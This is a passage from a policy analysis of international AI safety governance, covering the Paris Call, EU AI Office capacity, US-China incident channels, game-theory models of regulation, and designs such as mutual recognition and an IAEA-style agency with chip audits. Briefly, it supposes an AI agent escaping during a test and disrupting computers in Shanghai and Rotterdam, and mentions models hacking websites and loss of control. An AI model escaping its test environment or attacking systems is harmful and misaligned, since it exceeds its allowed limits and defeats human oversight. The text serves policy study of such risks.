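| Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, Spain | Signed | Not on the list |
| Japan, UK | Not on the list | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |
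| United States | Not on the list | Took part in the meeting but did not sign |
| China | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | For political leaders only | Signed |
| Google, Meta | For political leaders only | Not on the list |

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to the Call for Control as part of the groundwork, so France supports the earlier effort to that extent. It uses firmer language than the September call, whose signatories called on others to act. The Paris signatories wrote "we commit" and promised a structured framework for cooperation.

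The signatories' first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to ABC Color, the framework is to build on the Network's work and focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

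A good repository would improve on the Network's own reports, which sometimes omit which model got which score. A regulator in Kenya, for example, could see that three institutes had tested whether the same model could help with cyberattacks, and that one had given it a much larger token limit. But someone has to decide which results are sensitive, and if developers decide alone, the repository may fill with harmless results while the worrying ones stay private.

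The signatories also promised stronger systems for early alerts and for reporting serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible loss of control. They will consider a special mechanism for international cooperation on these alerts and reports. Governments plan to set up secure channels through which employees can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The AI Office already accepts such reports, so the new channels would make the most difference in countries that have nothing similar.

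The last group of commitments divides responsibility between developers and policymakers. Developers are to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, strengthen internal oversight and have a way to shut a model down. Policymakers are to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses a border. The signatories still have to work out the liability rules, which could matter a great deal to a hospital whose systems are attacked by a model running on servers in another country.

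The shutdown commitment does not affect copies of models whose weights are already public, such as some from Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* adds that the agreement gives no international authority the power to order a shutdown. Each developer therefore decides when to shut down its own models, even if its competitors are still selling similar ones.

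The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement. Stanciuc (2026) also notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. A company would keep its promise if it evaluated its model and published the result before release, whatever the result was. Libnanews (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement, and the Canadian outlet BetaKit said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

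The EU's rules are already stricter than the Paris Call in most respects for OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. All four have signed the Code of Practice, which sets deadlines and gives the AI Office documents to check. The Paris Call adds more for countries such as Canada and Norway that lack the AI Office's powers, because their leaders can now hold the companies to a public promise.

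OpenAI and Hugging Face have both signed the Paris Call. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face happened again, the signatories would expect OpenAI to give an early warning, but they have not agreed how early or to whom. The Code, by contrast, gives OpenAI five days to report such an attack to the AI Office if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach. In a case like the one involving Medicare, the Paris Call would not clearly help Australia, which has not signed it, though it did sign the Call for Control.

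The common framework may also be difficult to build without more governments. It relies on the Network, but only two of its ten members, Canada and France, signed the Paris Call. The AI Office and the American and British institutes could still contribute through their seats in the Network, but none of them has promised to do so under the Call. Google, one of the leading developers, is also absent from the signatories.

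After the meeting, according to Libnanews, Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi supported more technical exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could monitor models in different ways. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute. He also wants to put AI high on the agenda in 2027, when the UK chairs the G20, which includes the United States and China.

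## Political and institutional obstacles

The UK will need the support of the United States and China if it wants the G20 to act on AI in 2027. Both countries remain outside a shared regime mostly for lack of political will, which could change if their governments dropped their objections to international rules. Limited capacity is another obstacle. The EU's AI Office can test only as many models as its staff have time for, and hiring more engineers takes time.

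### US federal policy

The US government once supported much of what the EU now wants. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it joined 26 other governments and the EU in promising common risk thresholds, interoperable frameworks for managing risk and credible outside evaluations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. By the Paris summit nine months later, Donald Trump was president again, and his vice-president, JD Vance, warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Olson replied in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the Paris text was vague and hardly excessive. She thought the United States had probably refused to sign it because of growing fear of China.

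Trump has since called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax". In late September 2026, at the RAID Conference, a technology policy event in Brussels, Virkkunen acknowledged his government's opposition. She pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security anyway, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a POLITICO report. The US government fears that international rules would hold back innovation, but she argued that well-designed rules build the trust that innovation depends on. According to the Armenian news site mitk.am, she added that the EU would keep applying its own rules in the meantime.

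The pressure extends to trade. In August 2025 Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In September 2026 the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said in Riga that he would argue for cooperation on AI within limits. Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* quotes him as saying that the United States would not allow regulation of its companies that kept the country from overtaking China.

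It is hard to tell how much these threats have changed the EU's behaviour. The Commission has sent formal questions to American developers several times since August, although earlier probes had angered Washington, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* But officials can also respond to a threat by dropping a plan before anyone outside hears of it.

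Washington opposes binding rules much more than it opposes technical cooperation. The United States is still a member of the Network and wrote most of the draft behind its guidance on testing. American states have passed safety laws, and many companies also want rules. Swissinfo's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global* reports that Virkkunen pointed out that the heads of leading developers were themselves calling for global standards and safeguards. These calls deserve some caution, because a company can support rules in general and still fight any that would delay its next product.

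The White House responded to the summer's incidents with the voluntary accord of September 2026 on outside audits and board committees. The accord gives the AI Office no right to see the auditors' findings, but it may help the office indirectly, because the Commission's power to request information from a provider would probably extend to an auditor's report on model safety. If OpenAI's auditor found weak controls on the company's test environments, for example, the Commission could ask for the relevant pages and use them to decide what to test. It could not rely on such reports for long, because a company can leave the accord and the next auditor may write much less.

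The United States is also building its own forum, Pax Silica, a group of countries that want to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other things AI needs. It launched the group in December 2025, and on 15 November 2026 ten members signed a declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the UK. They plan five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence". The US government has used that term for AI since Trump renamed it by executive order, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains.

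Six of these ten countries also belong to the Network, while only two Network members signed the Paris Call. A government can take part in both, and the declaration mostly concerns factories and supply chains. But if the first working group produced common advice on regulation, it would do so with the United States as its strongest member, and the advice might well be less demanding than the AI Act. EU countries raised this concern before the signing. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists their objections as vague definitions, the talk of superintelligence and the risk to the EU's freedom to make its own rules.

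### The US-China channel

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on a direct channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) describes the channel as bilateral, so the EU is not part of it.

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of them. The channel would let each country warn the other of serious incidents. One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent said that Trump and Xi would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside a summit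 of Asian and Pacific leaders on 18 and 19 November. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

The EU's absence could matter in an emergency. Suppose an American AI agent escapes during a test and disrupts computers in Shanghai and then at the port of Rotterdam. Washington might warn Beijing within hours to show that the disruption was an accident, but it has made no similar promise to Brussels. The AI Office would have to wait for the developer's report, if the AI Act required one, and the disputed exemption for testing might give the developer a reason not to file it.

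Even so, Europeans benefit if the warning channel between the United States and China stops either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel also shows that governments with very different political systems can cooperate on testing and incident reports without first agreeing on regulation. The EU could propose a similar arrangement to either country. A basic channel needs little money or staff, so the main obstacle would be a lack of interest in Washington or Beijing.

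China also has plans for a wider regime. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 stressed every country's right to develop AI and supported a role for the UN. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. European governments would have to consider whether joining it would give them a say in Chinese safety work or mainly support China in its rivalry with the United States. If they joined but the United States did not, the organisation would still not cover most of the models that the AI Office supervises.

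Political differences of this kind are a reason to keep the first agreement narrow. *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) starts from two divisions, one between liberal and illiberal states and the other between states that put companies' interests first and states that put social well-being first. The United States and western Europe are close on the first but further apart on the second. Bayer therefore suggests leaving out subjects on which values differ, such as jobs and freedoms, and beginning with the danger that an AI system escapes human control, which threatens every state.

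The US-China dialogue gives her idea some support, since it focuses on shared dangers. But a narrow agreement would cover only part of what the EU's AI Act treats as systemic risk, which includes damage to fundamental rights. Agreement on the danger may also not be enough if each government still expects to lose by acting first.

### Why governments wait for one another

Von der Leyen and her commissioners have not decided whether to strengthen regulation, partly because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries do not follow. The New York Times based this finding on more than 20 interviews, according to Uuk's summary. In a simple model, the risk of such harm can keep every government from acting, even if all would be better off acting together.

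Imagine that two countries, A and B, each decide whether to require strict tests of new AI models. The model uses three invented numbers:

- *b* = 2 is the safety benefit to each country from one country's tests. Both countries gain, because attacks cross borders.
- *k* = 1 is what the tests cost the country that requires them.
- *d* = 2 is the business that moves to the other country if only one requires tests.

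If both countries require tests, each gets 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If only A does, A gets 2 − 1 − 2 = −1, while B enjoys the safety benefit and the extra business, and gets 2 + 2 = 4. If neither does, both get 0. In the table, A's result comes first:

| | B requires tests | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A requires tests | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| A holds back | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A does better by not requiring tests. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B requires them, and 0 instead of −1 if B does not. B faces the same choice, so neither requires tests and both get 0, although each would get 3 if both required them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

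If B requires tests, A gains from doing the same when 2*b* − *k* is more than *b* + *d*. If B holds back, A gains from acting alone when *b* − *k* − *d* is more than 0. Both conditions come down to the same one:

*b* > *k* + *d*

A country will require tests if its own safety benefit is greater than the cost of the tests and the lost business together. Several developments could change the outcome:

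| Change | *b* | Costs | Do the countries require tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | No |
| Each country's rules cover everyone who sells there, so *d* falls to 0.5 | 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Yes |
| Shared test reports halve *k* | 2 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | No |
| A serious accident doubles the value of safety | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes |
| Rules cover everyone who sells there, but a trading partner threatens tariffs that would cost 1 | 2 | 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 | No |

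The second row resembles the AI Act. A Californian company that avoids EU rules at home gains little in France, where the rules apply to it anyway. The third row suggests that interoperable documents are worth having but may not persuade a government that fears losing an industry. In the last row, a tariff threat cancels the advantage of regulating the whole market, which may be why the US government makes such threats.

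The real costs differ between the two sides. The United States has most of the leading developers and worries about losing ground to China, so its *d* is probably large. The EU has few such developers to lose and is more likely to be harmed by foreign companies releasing their models there late or not at all. If Virkkunen is right that rules make people more willing to use AI, the real cost of testing is also lower than the model assumes.

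Governments do not always wait for others to regulate first. The EU adopted the AI Act before any comparable American law existed, and California, New York and Illinois have since acted without a federal law. The argument that governments wait for each other explains their hesitation over new and costly duties better than it explains existing rules.

It also helps to explain what Virkkunen wants from an agreement. On 15 September 2026, she told journalists in Strasbourg that a global deal to slow AI down was not very realistic, because someone would always be ready to speed up. Whoever kept going during a slowdown might take the lead, which makes *d* very large. She preferred common safety rules, especially on cybersecurity, and gave the example of keeping the most advanced models away from terrorists. Such rules are less burdensome, and a rival gains less by ignoring them. Von der Leyen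 has proposed talks with the main developers on pacing the technology's growth. That aim is more ambitious, but it involves few companies and would not need every government's consent.

### The AI Office's workload

The AI Office would have few people to work on international cooperation even if other governments agreed to it. About 40 of its roughly 125 staff work in the safety unit. In *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, Stan (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. These figures come from different months and may not count the same posts, but they are all small for the job.

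A rough calculation shows what 40 people can do. Suppose half of them evaluate models full-time, in four teams of five, and each evaluation takes two months:

4 teams × 6 evaluations = 24 evaluations a year

If ten companies each released four new models or major updates a year, there would be 40 to test. The other 20 staff would have to read the companies' safety documents, follow up incidents and work with foreign institutes. The office can hire outside experts and concentrate on the riskiest models, so it doesn't need to test everything, but a large investigation would quickly use up the spare staff time.

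Mondaq notes that, besides general-purpose models, the office supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission has now put ChatGPT in the search engine category, which also brings it under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A different team in the Commission enforces that law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

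The Digital Omnibus adds to this work. It strengthens the office's powers over certain AI systems, including some built on general-purpose models, according to the Commission press release in 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. Without more staff, the office may give each case less attention.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, told POLITICO in September that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like. Key4biz's *AI, fuoco amico su von der Leyen* reports that he called the Commission's whole way of working unsuited to such rapid change. He also thought the Commission had been wrong, from the start of its term, to neglect liability for harm caused by AI. Brando Benifei, who helped to negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, considers the law sound on rogue agents but the staffing far too low. He wants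 the office to have more technical staff, political backing and operational independence.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replies that the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already forced companies to hand over information. He declined to say what information, so outsiders cannot judge how useful it was. In the office's defence, it had held its powers for less than two months when Voss spoke, and it had sent its first formal requests within the first month. Voss's complaint will be stronger if the office reaches its first anniversary without testing a model.

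The AI Office's shortage of experts is partly a matter of political will, because the EU decides how many posts to fund. But money alone would not solve it quickly, because few people can test the most capable models and AI companies want to hire them too. With more experts, the office could better challenge the companies' own judgements that worry Martino Lena, but it would first have to find and train them.

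### Deferred duties

The Digital Omnibus delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delays the rules for AI inside products that already have safety rules, such as machinery, by one year, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (new dates from McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, 2026).

Lawmakers wanted time to get the standards and other support ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. This is partly a problem of capacity, since the Commission could not simply adopt an international standard that defines risk differently. Fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act down, in the New York Times' account. The Parliament backed its version of the delay by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. That is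 89% of those who took part:

569 / (569 + 45 + 23) ≈ 0.89

The delay weakens the EU's case abroad. A foreign minister urged to match the AI Act's ambition can reply that the EU has postponed a large part of it. The New York Times described the Act, once a model for others, as a cautionary tale.

The EU can answer that the delay does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms. This distinction also helps reconcile two of Voss's statements. When negotiators agreed on the delay, he welcomed a "regulatory pause" that gave companies time to adapt, according to the EPP Group's *Agreement reached simpler AI rules and stronger safeguards*. That pause applied to high-risk systems, while his later criticism was about companies losing control of their models.

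A gap in liability law does affect those models. The EU shelved its plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm. Four lawmakers, including Benifei, want new provisions. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that if a model hacks a website after its provider has sold it, nobody knows who is ultimately responsible. This uncertainty could also complicate cooperation with other countries, because a foreign hospital harmed by a European model would face it too.

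### Dependence on American models

Having few developers of its own makes it easier for the EU to regulate but weakens its position in a dispute. If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw a model, the company would lose European customers, but the hospitals and banks using the model would also lose a tool. The US order of June 2026 showed that Washington can cause the same loss. An EU official admitted anonymously to AFP that long waits for access, like the one for Mythos, could happen again.

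Europe could reduce this dependence by building frontier models itself or by securing reliable access to foreign ones. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, considers both options and concentrates on access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Von der Leyen also seems to favour access. According to Key4biz, she said in her State of the Union speech in September that Europe does not need to be the first to develop AI and should aim to be the best at using it, wherever it comes from.

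The dependence is also mutual. At the G7 in June, von der Leyen told leaders that Europeans and Americans "use each other's trusted technology", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. American developers also want to sell in Europe's large and wealthy market, which gives the Commission some bargaining power. That power is strongest when the Commission asks for something easy to provide, such as a missing document or a test account, and weaker when it threatens to remove a model that millions of Europeans use, because the company may doubt that the Commission would do it. A fine avoids this problem, since the model stays available, but it could provoke the trade measures that Trump has threatened.

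This obstacle depends more on capacity than the others do. A government can quickly decide to sign an agreement, but even a well-funded laboratory would need years to match the leading American ones, which would keep improving in the meantime.

### Divisions among member states

EU governments disagree about how strict the rules should be. In spring 2026, a round of talks on the Digital Omnibus broke down after hours of negotiation, mainly over machinery and medical devices (Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*). The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, disagreed with his own coalition partner. The two sides later reached a compromise, so the dispute only delayed the law.

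Relations with the United States divide EU member states more deeply. Germany, the Netherlands, Greece, Finland and Sweden joined Pax Silica, as did the EU itself in June. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that France was among the loudest sceptics and described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in such splits, but took the French remark from a Euronews report.

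The San Francisco declaration reopened the argument. The Commission had not signed it by 16 November but was expected to within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* accepts that signing could give the EU better information about weak points in supply chains, but warns that Europe could share the burden of a rivalry it does not control, because the signatories will settle many of the practical rules later. The declaration is not binding, so signing it would not oblige the EU to change the AI Act.

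Member states also have different ideas about a global regime. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. France did not sign the first of the autumn's two calls but launched the second. When EU leaders discussed AI in Dublin on 13 November, their guests were Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer known for his warnings about the technology. Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) describes a discussion about building a European industry while keeping the technology responsible. Governments that support both aims can still disagree about which to put first when a safety rule would slow Mistral down.

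These divisions have less effect on the AI Office's daily work, because the Commission can question a model provider, test its models or fine it without getting 27 governments to agree. It does need their agreement for more money, a change in the law or a binding treaty. Under the EU's treaties, the Commission cannot open formal negotiations on such an agreement until the Council, where the member states' ministers meet, authorises them.

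## Designs for a shared regime

A shared regime could begin without a treaty. Companies might follow EU rules in other countries because one process is cheaper to run than several. Governments could go further by accepting each other's tests, certifying each other's regulators or creating an international agency.

### One process for every market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for cases in which companies follow EU rules worldwide, even in countries that do not require it. For example, a toy maker that removes a chemical from the toys it sells in Europe may find it cheaper to remove it from all its toys.

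Christoph applies this reasoning to general-purpose models. The EU has 450 million consumers, so most developers want to sell there and have to prepare the safety documents it requires anyway. If regulators elsewhere accept the same documents, a company saves money by preparing them once. EU practice then spreads even if no other government adopts the AI Act. He expects this mainly in countries that import AI. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer its own tests, even expensive ones, because they give local evaluators experience.

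An example with invented figures shows when the effect would fail. A company sells a model in the EU and four other jurisdictions. The EU process costs €20 million, and the process in each other jurisdiction costs €5 million. A separate EU version of the model would cost another €10 million. *L* is the profit the company would lose elsewhere by applying EU rules there, and *P* is its profit in the EU, both in millions of euros.

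| Choice | Cost in € million |
|---|---|
| Apply EU rules everywhere, with the other regulators accepting the EU documents | 20 + *L* |
| Build a separate EU version | 20 + 10 + (4 × 5) = 50 |
| Keep the model out of the EU | (4 × 5) + *P* = 20 + *P* |

The company applies EU rules everywhere if *L* is below both 30 and *P*. It withholds the model if *P* is below both 30 and *L*. If *L* and *P* are both above 30, it builds a separate version.

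The Brussels effect should spread documentation requirements more easily than restrictions on what models do. For documents, *L* is close to zero, because a safety report written for EU regulators does not make the model worse for users in Brazil. *L* can be large for a safeguard that also blocks legitimate work, such as a filter that refuses most questions about security flaws.

How easily a company can split its product also matters. Training a model is expensive, so a developer will rarely train a separate one for Europe, but it can switch a filter on or off by the customer's location. Anthropic had no such option after the US order of June 2026 because it could not check users' nationality in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Location is much easier to check than nationality, so an EU rule would seldom leave a company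 unable to treat users differently.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The dispute was mainly about data protection, not the AI Act. Meta gave these models away, so it had little direct income to lose in Europe. A company that sells subscriptions to millions of Europeans has a much larger *P*.

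The argument is currently weakest in assuming that other regulators will accept EU documents. If all four regulators in the example also insisted on their own process, applying EU rules everywhere would cost 40 + *L*, which is less than the cost of a separate version only if *L* is below 10. Christoph himself writes that a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore cannot easily reuse a report made for the AI Office, because the report isn't based on an agreed method.

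Besides a common summary for model reports, he wants the Commission to endorse minimum conditions for outside evaluators. These would build on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that covers independence, depth of access and transparency. He also proposes a light accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. This would help with the shortage of evaluators, but six months is a short time to establish that a firm can test for biological risks.

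The AI Office can publish a template or recommend conditions for evaluators without a new law, but it cannot make other governments accept the results. California, for example, lets developers follow equally strict federal rules on incident reports in place of its own, and it would have to extend that clause to EU rules.

### Accepting each other's evaluations

Under mutual recognition, governments would agree to accept each other's evaluations of AI models. To rely on a British evaluation, the AI Office would need comparable scores, but it would also need to be confident that the UK institute had competent staff, was independent of the developer, had tested the version on sale in Europe, and would report any mistake it found later. The UK would need the same confidence in the AI Office.

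Medicines inspection shows how long it can take to build trust between regulators. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of the agreement never fully worked. They revised it in 2017. The US Food and Drug Administration then assessed each EU country's inspectorate and finished in July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement.

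The result is that American inspectors normally no longer need to visit a factory in Ireland that Irish inspectors have already checked, although the US agency may still send them. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine. An AI agreement could divide responsibility the same way. The AI Office would accept that the UK institute had run a test properly, but would itself judge under EU law whether the risk was acceptable.

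Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU and the United States rely on each other to certify new aircraft. The manufacturer's home authority certifies the aircraft, and the other authority does a shorter check called validation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, validated it. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

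In both crashes, flight-control software pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made this software more powerful during development, but some of the officials assessing the aircraft did not know this. The FAA had also left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and EASA had relied on the FAA.

After the crashes, EASA conducted its own design review and test flights. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The agreement remained in force, but EASA now examines American designs more closely, especially new or safety-critical features.

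AI evaluation could fail in a similar way. A developer can make a model more capable after an institute has tested it, and the institute may depend on the developer to explain the change. A recognition agreement would therefore need a rule on updates. It could require the developer to tell both authorities about any change that might affect the test result, and let either of them reopen the test.

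Aviation also has a simple rule that the manufacturer's home authority tests first. Under the same rule, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be responsible for most frontier models, although it cannot compel developers to cooperate. If developers could instead choose any recognised institute, they might pick the most lenient. Faveri and colleagues list preventing such "venue shopping" among the aims of regulatory interoperability, and recognition without a common minimum standard would encourage it.

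Governments are not yet close to accepting each other's evaluation results. The UK and Norway plan to share good practice on testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do, and they want their rules to be more interoperable, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026). The statement's listed areas of cooperation do not include recognising each other's evaluations.

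The AI Act already lets the AI Office use a foreign report as evidence and appoint foreign experts. The office could also agree with another institute on how both should document their tests, in an arrangement like the one with Singapore. Binding recognition would need an international agreement and a change to the Act, which currently requires the Commission's own evaluation before it can request measures against a systemic risk. Article 39, on foreign testing bodies for high-risk systems, could be a model for the new text.

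### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. A new International AI Organization would assess how well a state supervises AI, and would not certify companies or models. The process would work roughly like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards, for example that developers must test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release.
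2. Each state puts the standards into its own law.
3. The organisation checks the law and how the state applies it.
4. Certified states ban imports of products that contain AI, or were made with it, from uncertified states. They may also stop exporting specialised chips to them.

The proposal borrows from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how states oversee air safety, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which audits how they combat money laundering. States would keep their own laws and regulators, and foreign inspectors would not need to enter AI laboratories. The organisation could be fairly small, since it would assess perhaps a few dozen governments instead of every model.

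The Paris Call shows why a minimum standard would be useful. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). But nobody checks whether an authority is competent, so a lax standard in one country counts as much as a strict one in another.

The Dutch page also gives a different list of who made this promise. It names nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK to the six on the Canadian list, and nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. If the Dutch list of countries is right, four of the Network's ten members signed the text rather than two.

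Certifying the EU and the United States would be difficult. The EU has a detailed law, but if the organisation rated effectiveness as well as legal requirements, as FATF does, it would find that the AI Office has yet to announce an evaluation. The United States has no comparable federal law, so the organisation would have to decide whether California's rules were enough. Those rules require no outside testing, and another state could still attract a developer with weaker ones.

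The import ban works best against small countries. If a few developers moved to an island with no AI rules, the certified states could refuse their products without losing much. The threat of a ban would have little influence on the United States because Europe depends on American models.

Chips may provide a better incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with a certified regime for frontier AI be allowed to import advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, which makes the chain easier to control. One of these companies is ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so Europe would have some influence. But most of the leading chips are American designs, and a country that designs its own chips has less to fear from an export ban.

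A milder penalty might be easier to agree on. EU law requires banks to make extra checks on business involving certain high-risk countries, and the Commission considers FATF's lists when choosing those countries. A model from an uncertified country could similarly face an extra evaluation before sale.

The AI Act does not provide for this, because it classifies models regardless of their country of origin. The Commission could help write minimum standards and informally assess other countries' rules. An import ban or an automatic extra test would require new EU law, which would have to comply with world trade rules on discrimination. Controls on chip exports fall under a separate EU law, and national governments issue the licences.

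### An agency on the nuclear model

The Call for Control asked UN members to explore an institution that Støre compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the institution is still only an idea. According to Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*, leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting on 28 October, and experts were to discuss possible international mechanisms afterwards.

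States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the records, measure the material, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. If a state breaks its commitments, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot force it to stop.

Under Belfield's plan, national regulators would do much of the work, while an AI agency would develop common safeguards and monitor how countries applied them.

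| Object | What to check | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Whether they are where the owner says and nobody has tampered with them | National regulators, later with agency inspectors |
| Large data centres | Whether reports of their use match what the chips are doing | Auditors, later with agency inspectors |
| Training runs | Whether the developer gave notice and assessed the risks beforehand | National regulators, monitored by the agency |
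| Finished models | Whether they have dangerous capabilities | AI institutes |

Under one proposal for checking data centres, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use without seeing what it is computing.

Suppose a secret run occupies 2% of the chips in a data centre. If the auditor tests 100 chips, the chance of missing the run is about:

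0.98^100 ≈ 0.13

With 200 chips, the chance falls to about 2%. A late answer can have an innocent cause, such as a broken cable, so it would only be a reason to investigate. The method cannot find chips the auditor does not know about, so Belfield also proposes a registry of advanced chips and random audits of who holds them.

He sees good reasons for the nuclear comparison. Training a frontier model takes huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and scarce chips. The supply chain is even more concentrated than in the nuclear industry, where each controlled item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. In 2024 he expected that governments could focus on five to ten companies.

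The comparison fails first on quantity. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which someone might make a bomb, and this figure changes little from year to year. There is no such stable figure for AI. If a modern chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a training run of 10^26 operations needs:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time

That is about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for the same capability every year, an eighth as many chips, about 3,600, would be enough after three years. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and inspecting more places. Belfield acknowledges that large algorithmic gains, or training spread over many sites, would make his plans much less attractive.

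Unlike plutonium, a model's weights can also be stolen without anything going missing, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Inspectors who counted chips perfectly could still miss the theft. They also would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from models already trained. An agency would have to look at how companies use models internally as well as how they train them.

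Even the nuclear inspection system has missed secret programmes. Until 1991 the IAEA mostly inspected sites that states had declared, and Iraq pursued nuclear weapons largely without the agency's knowledge. States later agreed on wider inspection rights, but each state had to accept them separately. An AI agency that checked only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

If an agency has the power to convene states over a dangerous model, governments would need to settle at least part of their response beforehand, because a developer ready to release its model is unlikely to wait for a long negotiation. Suppose an AI institute finds that a new model can break into most hospital networks without help. The agency could call governments together within days, and they might delay the release, give hospitals time to repair their systems, or simply disagree.

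The AI Act would let the AI Office do some of this work in Europe. The Office can evaluate models and might be able to appoint specialists from an international agency as its experts. Nuclear inspectors from the European Atomic Energy Community have long worked alongside the IAEA's in EU countries. The AI Office could play a similar part, with an international agency observing its work and checking some results.

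Most of the rest would need new law. The AI Act does not regulate chips or give anyone the right to inspect a data centre for undeclared training. Its clause on sharing confidential information does not mention international organisations, so the agency could not count on receiving full model reports. The agency would need a treaty to gain its own right to inspect, and that treaty would bind only the states that joined.

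### Enforcement first

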